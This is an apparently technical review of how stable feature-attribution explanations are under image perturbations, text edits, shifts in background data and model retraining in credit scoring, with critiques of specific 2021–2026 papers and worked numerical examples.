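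A serious weakness of the numerator is that a feature with a tiny attribution can dominate it. Suppose one applicant's attributions are 0.50 for loan size and 0.001 for number of dependants, and a near-identical applicant's are 0.45 and 0.003. The attribution for loan size has changed by 10% and the one for dependants by 200%. The combined change is √(0.1² + 2²) = 2.002, almost all of it from a feature too minor to mention to the applicant. If the inputs differ by 1%, RIS is about 200 with that feature and 10 without it.

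An attribution of exactly zero makes the formula undefined, since ε only keeps the denominator from being zero. LIME produces such zeros whenever it limits the number of features. Tables often contain inputs equal to zero, which cause the same problem in the denominator of RIS. An explainer that assigns attributions near zero to many features can therefore score badly even if the main reasons it gives never change.

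### A benchmark for images

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) used changes that cameras and software make instead of tiny perturbations. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it sideways by 20 pixels, multiplied its brightness by 1.5, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, or compressed it as a JPEG at quality 40.

FASS first discards any pair where the model's top class differs between the original and the altered copy. An attribution explains a particular class, so comparing the explanation of "dog" with the explanation of "cat" would measure the model's fragility rather than the explanation's. The filter doesn't consider confidence, so a pair passes even if the model's confidence in "dog" falls from 95% to 40%, as long as "dog" is still the top class.

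Each surviving pair gets three scores:

- Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the averages, variances and covariance of the two heatmaps in small windows. It is 1 for identical maps.
- The rank score is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all the values in the map. Unrelated rankings score 0.5.
- The overlap score is one minus the top-k Jaccard distance, with k = 100 out of 150,528 values.

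The FASS score is the plain average of the three.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). GradientSHAP approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients at random points between the image and a baseline. With a single baseline, as in this study, it is close to a random estimate of Integrated Gradients. They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet (1,000 categories), CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and COCO (everyday scenes with many objects).

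### How few pairs survive the filter

The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives the percentage of pairs that kept their predicted class. For rotation and noise, the table below shows the average across the four models. For the other changes, it shows the highest percentage for any model.

| Dataset | Rotation | Noise | Shift | Brightness | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55% | 71% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
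| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 20% | 0.6% | 9.0% | under 0.1% |
| COCO | 58% | 76% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11.7% |

In 32 of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and change, fewer than one pair in a thousand survived. That means fewer than ten pairs on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 40 on ImageNet, which contradicts the main paper's figure of 553 for the smallest number in any condition.

The ImageNet figures are also hard to believe. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that black borders, saturated pixels and compression blocks disrupted the models' predictions, but a fault in the processing seems at least as likely. Networks trained on ImageNet usually tolerate a 20-pixel shift or moderate compression, and the predictions of these networks stayed the same for 71% of images under noise that looks much worse.

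The predictions on the other two datasets are odd. For CIFAR-10, the models labelled blurry enlargements of the images with ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the final layer with one for 80 object types and did no further training, so that layer's weights were apparently still random. A random layer can give very different pictures the same label, which may be why COCO's predictions stayed the same more often than ImageNet's under both rotation and noise. The main paper ranks ImageNet first, with 63.3%, but that figure averages only the results for rotation and noise. Over all five changes, ImageNet's average is about 25%, against 27% for COCO.

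The conditions with almost no pairs can change the ranking of explainers. On COCO, LIME scores higher than GradientSHAP (0.470 vs. 0.458) when all five changes count equally. With only rotation and noise, which have thousands of pairs, LIME scores lower (0.427 vs. 0.513). The next table therefore uses only those two changes, with FASS scores averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Change | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LIME |
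|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rotation | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | Noise | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| COCO | Rotation | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| COCO | Noise | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM ranks first in every row. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also conclude that, for every explainer and dataset, rotation disturbs explanations more than noise does. The results in their supplement support this on ImageNet and mostly on COCO, but on CIFAR-10 noise disturbed Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP slightly more than rotation did.

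### What the scores reward

A larger problem with the rotation scores is that FASS compares the two heatmaps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back. When a picture of a dog is rotated, a good heatmap should move with the dog's head, but FASS counts that movement as instability. A point 80 pixels from the centre moves about 21 pixels in a 15-degree rotation. If the 100 highest values are in a small patch there, a correct explainer will have an overlap score of zero.

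This helps Grad-CAM because, on the convolutional networks, it uses a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are each 32 pixels wide, so a 21-pixel movement is less than one cell. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid filters out small changes. Grad-CAM also does best under noise, which doesn't move anything in the image, so misalignment can't be the whole explanation. But a blurred map also has less detail that could change.

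The rank scores also look better than they are. On ImageNet, the main paper reports 0.97 for Grad-CAM, 0.60 for Integrated Gradients and 0.58 for LIME as ordinary correlations. The published FASS scores are the plain averages of the three columns, so these appear to be rescaled values, where 0.5 is chance level. Converted back, the correlations are 0.93, 0.21 and 0.16. LIME's pixel rankings before and after the change are barely related, which undercuts the paper's claim that LIME preserves the order of importance while the regions it highlights move.

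The design also puts LIME at a disadvantage in other ways. LIME gives one value to each patch of about 500 pixels, so the "top 100" is an arbitrary choice among about 1,500 tied values. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also report no test that runs LIME twice on the same image, so its score includes an unknown amount of random variation between runs.

They conclude that the choice of explainer matters more than the choice of model. The average gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients is 0.21, while the largest difference they found between models with the same explainer is 0.09. Results under noise on ImageNet are a large exception to these averages. There, Integrated Gradients scores 0.77 on the vision transformer and 0.61 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. It is only 0.05 behind Grad-CAM on the transformer but 0.27 behind on DenseNet-121, so the overall ranking is little help in choosing an explainer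 for a transformer.

### Neighbours with the opposite prediction

In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) compared SHAP explanations of records with those of nearby counterfactuals, which FASS would discard. A counterfactual is an altered record that gets a different prediction, such as a refused loan application that is approved once the amount is slightly reduced. The researchers generated counterfactuals with the program DiCE, removed duplicates, kept the nearest few, and measured how much each feature's SHAP value changed between the original and these neighbours. They tested models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees on four tabular datasets common in fairness research, and also compared the stability of explanations between groups of people.

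DiCE is itself random, and Conti and colleagues found that feature rankings derived from it were sometimes hardly more stable across reruns than random rankings. Käsbohrer and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling counterfactuals from several random seeds. They also use the same background data for every explanation, so changes in that data can't cause shifts in the explanations.

Some shift is unavoidable here, because SHAP values always add up to the output minus its average. If the logit falls from 0.4 to −0.4 as an applicant crosses the boundary, the attributions must fall by 0.8 in total. For logistic regression, filling in absent features independently gives feature i an attribution of wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where wᵢ is its weight and x̄ᵢ its background average. Between inputs x and x′, this attribution shifts by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the amount by which the feature changed the logit, so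 the shift is not an error in SHAP.

The results therefore can't be read as FASS scores for tables. They measure how different the reasons look on the two sides of a decision, a comparison that FASS excludes. Only movement beyond the required total is informative, for example if loan size rises by 2 while savings fall by 2.8.

### Whether the model or the explainer is unstable

A model can give the same prediction for two nearby inputs even when different features determine it. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of two scores, so its output is 0.50 for both (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50). The plain gradient is (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. Both are correct, because only the larger score affects the output. The inputs are 0.014 apart and the explanations are 1.41 apart, so the local Lipschitz ratio is 100.

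With a background record of (0, 0), the exact SHAP values are (0.255, 0.245) for the first input and (0.245, 0.255) for the second. The ratio is now 1. For the same model, one explainer correctly computes a rate of change and the other a share of the total. The top feature still switches in both explainers, so SHAP would also count as unstable under a measure based on ranks.

Any test that relies on the output also fails on this example. The pair would pass a filter like the one in FASS. ROS would divide by ε, because the output change is zero, and give a very large instability score. RRS may do better, because a network that computes this maximum may have a hidden unit that switches off between the two inputs. But hidden activations can also change without affecting the output, and RRS would then understate the instability of an explainer whose explanations change when they shouldn't.

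Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, proposed defining similarity by what the model has learned, so that two images are similar if they are reasonably close and the model gives the predicted class nearly the same logit. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average l2 distance between an image's explanation and those of similar images. To find similar images, they trained a separate generative network for each original, which took between 46 seconds and three minutes.

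Random noise can change a model's prediction, so measures that use noisy copies of an input partly measure how fragile the model is. In one example, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the copies, and noise of at most 0.06 changed it for 85%. Kiourti and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pairs of models, one trained well and the other badly on the same data. The two models' accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 model but fourth for the badly trained one. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order for both models every time.

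A constant order is weaker evidence than it seems, because OSR is defined with raw distances. Halving every attribution halves the score, so explainers that usually give small attributions would score as robust for any model. The examples also allowed the logit to differ by as much as 5, which is a loose definition of "similar". If the other logits stay the same, a difference of 5 changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150. The two inputs in the maximum example have equal outputs, so OSR would still count the correct gradient as unstable.

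Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) give evidence in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that a model affects how stable its explanations are. They trained the same network on the same data with no limit, a loose limit or a tight limit on how fast its output could change as the input changed. The tighter the limit, the more stable the explanations from SHAP and two other explainers that work by removing features.

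They also proved that limiting how fast a model's output can change limits how fast its SHAP explanations can change. Each attribution is an average of differences between two model outputs. If neither output can change by more than L times the distance between two inputs, each attribution can change by at most 2L times that distance, and the whole list of d attributions by at most 2√d · L times that distance. For a model with 16 features, the limit for the whole list is 8L times the distance. The measured changes were usually well below this limit.

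An explainer can also do well on one model and badly on another. Khan and colleagues scored LIME and SHAP by the probability that nearby inputs get nearby attributions. LIME beat SHAP on all four benchmark datasets when the model was a neural network, but lost on three of the four when it was logistic regression. This score has the same weakness as OSR, since smaller attributions make it easier to pass, but a ranking of explainers that doesn't name the model would still be misleading.

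When an explainer has no random step, any difference between its explanations of two inputs comes from the model and the explainer's definition, so only the choice of definition is open to criticism. LIME and Kernel SHAP use random sampling, which can add noise to the difference. Running them repeatedly on one input measures this noise, but few of the studies above separate it from the change due to the model and the definition.

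### When smoothing guarantees stability

In the maximum example, SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 turns the explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) into roughly (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). The ratio drops from 100 to 5.6, because two inputs 0.014 apart have nearly the same noisy copies.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a theorem. According to the theorem, if the model's gradient never exceeds G, the smoothed explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between two inputs. This limit is too low. In the example above it would be 5, but the ratio reaches 5.6. For f(x) = |x| it would be 0.5/σ, but the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/σ near zero. A limit of about 0.8G/σ does hold, so their conclusion still holds that more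 noise guarantees more stability and that models with steep gradients need more noise.

They also proved that a simplified version of LIME, which makes copies of the input with Gaussian noise and weights them equally, converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad and has the same guarantee. Ordinary LIME for tables lacks this guarantee because it sorts numbers into bins by default. Khan and colleagues point out that inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, but two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different ones, however close they are.

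The guarantee applies to the average over infinitely many copies. For SmoothGrad, the number of copies needed in theory grows with (G/error)², but only with the logarithm of the number of features. In the experiments, far fewer copies were enough.

### What smoothing loses

SmoothGrad's average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model whose output at each point is the original model's average output over the noisy copies. The explanation is therefore faithful to the smoothed model, which differs more from the original when the original varies quickly. If the original's output contains a wave sin(ωx), averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave by exp(−ω²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, a slow wave with ω = 5 keeps 88% of its height and a fast one with ω = 20 keeps 14%.

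In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that the fast variation in gradient heatmaps comes from the network and is not only noise in the explanation. Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a sharp corner at zero, and such networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. They trained otherwise identical networks with this corner rounded off to different degrees. They measured the graininess of a heatmap by its expected frequency, ∫ ω S(ω) dω, where S(ω) is the strength of the pattern at spatial frequency ω. On average, networks with sharper corners produced grainier gradient heatmaps.

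The explanation gap is the difference in expected frequency between the original model and its smoothed substitute. Grad-CAM also has an explanation gap, because it explains only the last part of the network. By this account, speckle in a plain gradient map often correctly shows that the model uses fine detail, and a clean map hides this.

In the tests by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by setting random groups of pixels to a baseline value and correlating the fall in the output with the sum of those pixels' attributions. Smoothing is probably not the only cause of the low score, because this test puts plain gradients at a disadvantage. In a linear model, removing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times its value. Integrated Gradients returns that product, while a plain gradient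 returns only the weight.

A related technique, randomized smoothing, gives certificates for individual images. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and reports the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this to heatmaps by treating them as segmentations, in which every pixel has a label, and certifies each pixel separately.

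R is an l2 distance over the whole image, so it is smaller than it sounds. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard colour image, shifts each value by less than a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. By comparison, the noise in FASS has a typical l2 size of about 58.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticize earlier certificates for requiring heavily smoothed classifiers and still guaranteeing little. They estimate a probability instead of requiring certainty, which works for any classifier, and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. They call an explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when the model sees the selected features plus a few others. An explanation that is stable in this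 sense could still change completely for a slightly different image.

Smoothing the model during training avoids the explanation gap, because the explanation then describes the model people use. Mehrpanah and colleagues rounded off the ReLU corner, and Khan and colleagues limited how fast the output can change. Both obtained smoother explanations without blurring them afterwards. However, a smoothed model cannot react as sharply to small differences in its input, so a hospital or lender would have to check whether it still predicts as well.

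## Explanations compared across film reviews and across changing credit data

A photograph and its noisy copy show the same thing, so it is natural to expect similar explanations for them. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend this expectation to film reviews that share only a label. They argue that a model should classify two reviews as negative for similar reasons, and that low similarity is a sign of unreliable reasoning.

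### A similarity score for reviews with the same label

Their Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is an average over N pairs of reviews with the same label:

ESS = (1/N) · Σ cos(S(x₁), S(x₂))

Here S(x) is the list of SHAP values for the words of review x. The score is close to 0 for unrelated lists. Despite its name, it measures consistency across samples.

Sakib and colleagues trained three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, to classify reviews, and then tested them. The reviews came from SST-2, which has short passages, and IMDB, which has full-length reviews. They also made copies of the reviews in which each word had a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary. These replacements should not change a review's label.

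| Model | SST-2 train | SST-2 test | IMDB train | IMDB test | Fall after synonym edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.135 | 0.110 | 0.180 | 0.149 | 10–14% |
| RoBERTa | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 9–10% |
| DistilBERT | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 13% or more |

All the scores are low, and DistilBERT's are almost zero. DistilBERT's similarity score fell by a larger proportion than RoBERTa's under the edits, and the absolute fall was small only because the score started so low. Sakib and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DistilBERT's explanations held up better.

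Cosine similarity requires two lists whose entries correspond. Loan applicants all have the same features, but two reviews may have no words in common, and the paper gives no rule for matching them. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose one review reads "dull plot" and another reads "wooden acting", and that "dull" and "wooden" each have an attribution of 0.6 towards a negative label, while "plot" and "acting" each have 0.1. Matching the words by position gives a cosine similarity of 1, but matching each word only with itself gives 0 because the reviews share no words.

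| Pair of reviews | Matched by position | Matched by vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| "Dull plot" and "Wooden acting" | 1 | 0 |
| "Dull plot" and "Plot dull" | 0.32 | 1 |

If Sakib and colleagues matched attributions by position, a score like BERT's could arise without any shared reasoning. The words of a negative review push the output towards "negative" on average, so the average attributions for any two negative reviews have the same sign. If attributions have mean m and standard deviation s, two long, otherwise unrelated lists have an expected cosine of about m²/(m² + s²), which is 0.15 when m is only 0.42 times s. The paper doesn't include a comparison with pairs of opposite labels, which would show how much of the score depends on the label.

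Noise in the explainer lowers the score instead. Kernel SHAP ran each model only 100 times per review, too few to determine a separate attribution for every word of a long IMDB review. If the attributions from two runs on the same review had a cosine similarity of 0.5, independent noise of that size would also halve the similarity between different reviews, for example from 0.30 to 0.15. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer's noise affects ESS, but they don't report reruns that would measure it.

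### Two negative reviews with different reasons

The premise is as doubtful for film reviews as for refused loans, even with a perfect explainer and a sensible way to match words.

 

A model that adds up a fixed weight for each word treats every review the same way. If one reviewer complains about a dull plot and another about wooden acting, the exact SHAP values still fall on different words, so the cosine similarity between the two explanations, computed over the vocabulary, is correctly 0.

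A worse model could have a higher ESS. If it relied only on a rating such as "2/10" instead of the prose, its explanations of all negative reviews with that rating would be nearly identical. A high ESS can therefore result from a shortcut, while a model that picks up many kinds of complaint can have a low one. Sakib and colleagues present the score as a way to detect faulty predictions, but they report averages and no test of whether it identifies predictions already known to be faulty.

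The drop in similarity after the synonym edits is also hard to interpret, because the study compared edited reviews with each other rather than with their originals. If two reviews both contain "dull" and each copy has a 20% chance of replacement, both keep the word only 64% of the time. If the explanations are matched by vocabulary, their similarity would fall even if the model treated synonyms identically. Comparing each edited review with its original, and each new word with the one it replaced, would measure input stability directly.

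RoBERTa's explanations were the most consistent but did worst on the paper's fidelity test. Masking the five words with the largest SHAP values lowered RoBERTa's confidence by only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 to 2.5 points for BERT. This comparison is tentative because Sakib and colleagues define fidelity as the fall in confidence in one place and as a correlation in another. A very confident model may also lose little confidence when five words are masked.

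### One applicant and two populations

Credit data avoid the matching problem because every applicant has the same features, but the applicants and the economy change over time, which can affect explanations. For example, suppose a lender uses a linear model that scores applicants as 2 × income + savings, both in thousands of dollars, with a pass mark of 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 90, so the lender refuses the loan.

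 As in logistic regression, each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient wᵢ times the distance of the applicant's value xᵢ from the background mean mᵢ:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

The table explains the same refusal against two populations.

| Background | Mean income | Mean savings | Mean score | Income attribution | Savings attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 | 14 | 84 | +10 | −4 |
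| Applicants who just passed | 46 | 9 | 101 | −12 | +1 |

Only savings count against this person when they are compared with all applicants, but only income does when they are compared with those who just passed. Both explanations are exact, so no sample size would make them agree. Hwang and colleagues found that redrawing background records at random also changes explanations, but larger samples reduce that variation.

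American lenders face this choice. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of Regulation B, describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons for a refusal. A lender may cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or of all applicants. For a linear scorecard, both methods use the formula above, with different values of m. The lender in the example could apparently give either income or savings as the main reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that this year's changes to Regulation B did not affect the interpretation.

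The choice of comparison group can change the explanation even when everyone in the group passed. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency was the main reason for the applicant's lower score when the comparison was with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit use was the main reason when the comparison was with those who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

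Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in real data in *Do not explain without context*. They explained one prediction for a borrower in the Give Me Some Credit dataset by comparing the borrower with everyone, with people who had repaid and with people who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature in the first two explanations. In the comparison with defaulters, late payments and use of revolving credit mattered more. The attribution for revolving credit changed sign in one of the comparisons.

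*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background data to fit the question. Someone who wants to know why other people got a loan needs a comparison with applicants who were approved, rather than with the average of all applicants, many of whom the lender also refused. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference if their distributions match, but becomes a problem if there is a substantial shift between them.

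### Retraining on shifted data

When a lender retrains its model, the coefficients change. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an applicant who is told that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal. The applicant earns more and reapplies, but the lender has updated the model, and the credit score now matters most.

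They worked out how far such an update can move an explanation, using plain gradients. For a linear model the gradient is simply w, so background data play no part. Their argument has two steps, and the first limits how far the model's parameters θ can move:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L · d / γ), apart from a small constant

The distance d between the datasets comes from pairing each old record with a new one in the way that minimizes the total distance within pairs. L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change as the input changes. γ is the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

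The old parameters still fit the new data fairly well, with a loss at most about L · d above the minimum. Weight decay makes the loss rise by at least γ times the squared distance from that minimum, so the new parameters can't be far from the old ones. Quadrupling the shift doubles the limit on this distance, and increasing the weight decay tenfold divides it by about 3.2.

The second step multiplies how far the parameters move by the gradient's average sensitivity to them. For a network with one hidden layer, this sensitivity is lower when the weights are small and when the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, has low curvature. The theory thus predicts more stable explanations with a smaller shift, more weight decay, a smaller Lipschitz constant and less curvature.

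The proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum and is quadratic around it, which is rarely true of a neural network. More important for lending, d measures only changes in the inputs. If a recession made the same kinds of borrowers default more often, d would be zero, even though the retrained model could differ greatly. Meyer and colleagues intended the limits as a guide to which training choices help, not as numerical estimates.

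Their experiments support the guide. In one, a small network predicted whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. They trained it on World Health Organization data from before 2012 and then updated it with the full dataset, either by fine-tuning the old parameters or by retraining from scratch. The table gives the average l2 change in the gradients.

| Activation and weight decay | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
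|---|---|---|
| ReLU, none | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Softplus (a smooth ReLU), 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| ReLU, 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The last row looks better than it is, because weight decay tends to shrink the gradients. If every gradient became ten times smaller, so would the l2 change, even if the ranking of the features changed as much as before. But on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, weight decay and lower curvature also raised the share of top-five features that stayed the same, with the same sign, which the scale of the gradients can't explain.

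The choice of explainer made a much larger difference. Meyer and colleagues added slight noise to the HELOC training data, retrained, and counted the applicants whose top three features and their signs stayed the same. The share was 90% for SmoothGrad, 19% for Kernel SHAP, 18% for LIME and 7% for plain gradients. Sampling noise in LIME and Kernel SHAP probably explains part of the gap. SmoothGrad's averaging can also hide local detail. All the models started from the same random weights, so the figures don't include the effect of changing the training seed.

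Meyer and colleagues advise lenders to use smooth activations and as much weight decay as accuracy allows, and to fine-tune where possible. This advice is sensible when the shift in the data is mostly noise. When the causes of default have changed, a lender wants the model to change too, and the old explanation would be wrong about the new model. A stable explanation also doesn't guarantee that an applicant who follows it will be approved, since the lender may have raised its approval threshold.

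### Following explanations through time

Shivogo (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, tried to steady the explanations by changing SHAP instead of the model. The study used simulated loans from 2015 to 2024, over which the default rate rose from about 15% to over 23%. Each year Shivogo retrained a boosted-tree model on all earlier years and compared ordinary SHAP, with a fixed background, to three adaptive variants:

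- Method A reweights each feature's SHAP values according to how much the feature's distribution has shifted.
- Method B replaces the background with recent borrowers, such as those from the last six months.
- Method C trains a small linear model to predict the SHAP values and corrects them when they depart from past patterns.

Ordinary SHAP left little room for improvement because its global explanations changed little from year to year. Their cosine similarities were 0.991 to 0.998, and their top-ten lists differed by at most one feature. Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.758 and 0.912, so at most about 12% of pairs changed order.

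Shivogo reports that Method B was the most consistent, Method C was comparable and Method A had mixed results. The paper's summary figures for the adaptive approach, a cosine of about 0.995 and a tau of about 0.89, are within the range for ordinary SHAP, so they don't establish a substantial gain.

Method B can also make a summary more stable while making individual explanations less stable. Suppose the coefficient for income stays at 2, half of all applicants earn 10 below the mean and half earn 10 above it, and the mean rises from 35 to 55 over several years.

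| | Fixed background | Recent background |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute attribution of income | 20, then 40 | 20, then 20 |
| Attribution for someone who always earns 40 | +10, then +10 | +10, then −30 |

Using recent borrowers as the background leaves the global explanation unchanged, but it greatly changes the same model's explanation for the person with an income of 40. The new explanation may be right, since 40 is now a low income, but it compares the person with a different group. The unchanged global figure therefore doesn't prove that individual explanations are stable.

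In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) separated changes in the data from changes in the model. Wu trained one fraud model on the first three months of a synthetic set of card transactions and used it to generate explanations for the next 21 months. Wu retrained a second version every month. The Jensen-Shannon distance in the table measures how much the features' shares of total importance changed from one month to the next, with 0 meaning no change.

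| Transactions explained | Fixed model | Monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Fraudulent | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 |

Retraining tripled the change in explanations across all transactions but increased it by only about 30% for fraud. Wu warns that a chart of all transactions can look steady while the explanations of fraud cases, which are the ones investigators read, are changing.

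Some of this contrast comes from sample size. Wu used up to 2,000 transactions a month for the overall figure but had only 258 to 592 frauds. The overall distance fell from 0.017 with 1,000 transactions to 0.012 with 2,000 and 0.009 with 5,000, which is close to the pattern sampling error alone would produce. By the same rule, 400 ordinary transactions would give a distance of about 0.027. Explanations of fraud still moved about twice as much as that, rather than the nearly five times the table suggests.

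Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose a single score for a whole sequence of explanations. Their Temporal Consistency Index (TCI) follows one number over time, such as a feature's median SHAP value in each period. A moving average with a correction for trends predicts the next value, and the score falls when the prediction is wrong:

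TCI = 1 − average of r² / (τ² + r²)

Here r is the prediction error divided by the typical spread of the sequence, and τ sets how large an error must be to matter. When r = τ, the penalty is half the maximum for that period.

The index measures predictability, so a feature that climbs steadily from last place to first can score well. Because the index divides by the spread, erratic movements of 0.001 in a trivial feature get the same score as movements of the same shape a hundred times larger in the main one. One complete reversal among eight equally weighted steps lowers the score by at most 0.125 at the step where it happens. Ostrowski and colleagues also report each step's contribution, which is more useful for finding such a reversal.

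They tested the index on simulated data with known shifts, and the contributions rose where the data changed. They trained each model once and left it fixed, although the title refers to evolving contexts. The experiment therefore shows that the index responds to new data, but not how it behaves when a lender also updates the model.

### Separating the causes

The value of wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) can change between two datasets only if the model w, the cases x or the reference data m changes. A comparison is easiest to interpret when only one of the three changes.

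| What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cases and reference data | The new model uses the features differently |
| Reference data | Model and cases | The explanation answers a different question |
| Cases | Model and reference data | The model is scoring a different population |

When several factors change at once, such as the model and the background data, there is more than one way to divide the difference between them, even if the attributions are exact. For example, an applicant has an income of 50, and an update raises the coefficient from 2 to 3 while the background mean rises from 35 to 45. The attribution falls from 30 to 15. Changing the model first adds 15, and then changing the background subtracts 30. In the opposite order, changing the background subtracts 20, and then changing the model adds 5. The model's share of the change is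 15 or 5, depending on the order. An auditor can report both figures or average them, as Shapley's rule would.

A lender can measure the effect of a model update by explaining the same past applicants with the old and new models, using the same background data. Changing the background data afterwards shows how much the explanations depend on it. Wu similarly tests the effect of new cases by keeping the model fixed. Shivogo's yearly comparison changes both the model and the cases, and Method B also changes the background data, so a shift in its rankings cannot be attributed to any one change.

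Comparisons between unrelated datasets support much weaker conclusions. Attributions from two lenders are comparable only if the features mean the same thing and the values use the same scale, since a value in probability can't be compared with one in log odds. The ESS results are similarly hard to compare. BERT scored 0.110 on SST-2 and 0.149 on IMDB, but IMDB reviews are longer and share more common words, so the gap could appear even if BERT processed both datasets in exactly the same way.

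## Retraining a credit model whose features are correlated

A lender can keep the applicants, the background data and the training records fixed, retrain its model with a new random seed, and still get different explanations. This happens most easily when two features carry much the same information, as income and debt-to-income ratio do. The ratio is a person's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income, so it tends to be low when income is high. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, put the absolute correlation between the two at roughly 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. They prove that no single ranking of such features can match every model that training might produce.

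### How one split decides which feature gets the credit

Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each predicting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. To grow a tree, the training program tries cut-off points on every feature and keeps the one that reduces the error most. Suppose that, in the first tree, splitting applicants at an income of 40 reduces the error by 10.2%, and splitting at a debt ratio of 0.35 reduces it by 10.1%. The program picks income. But lenders often train each tree on a random 80% of the records, and with another random seed the reductions might be 10.0% and 10.3%, so the program would pick debt ratio instead.

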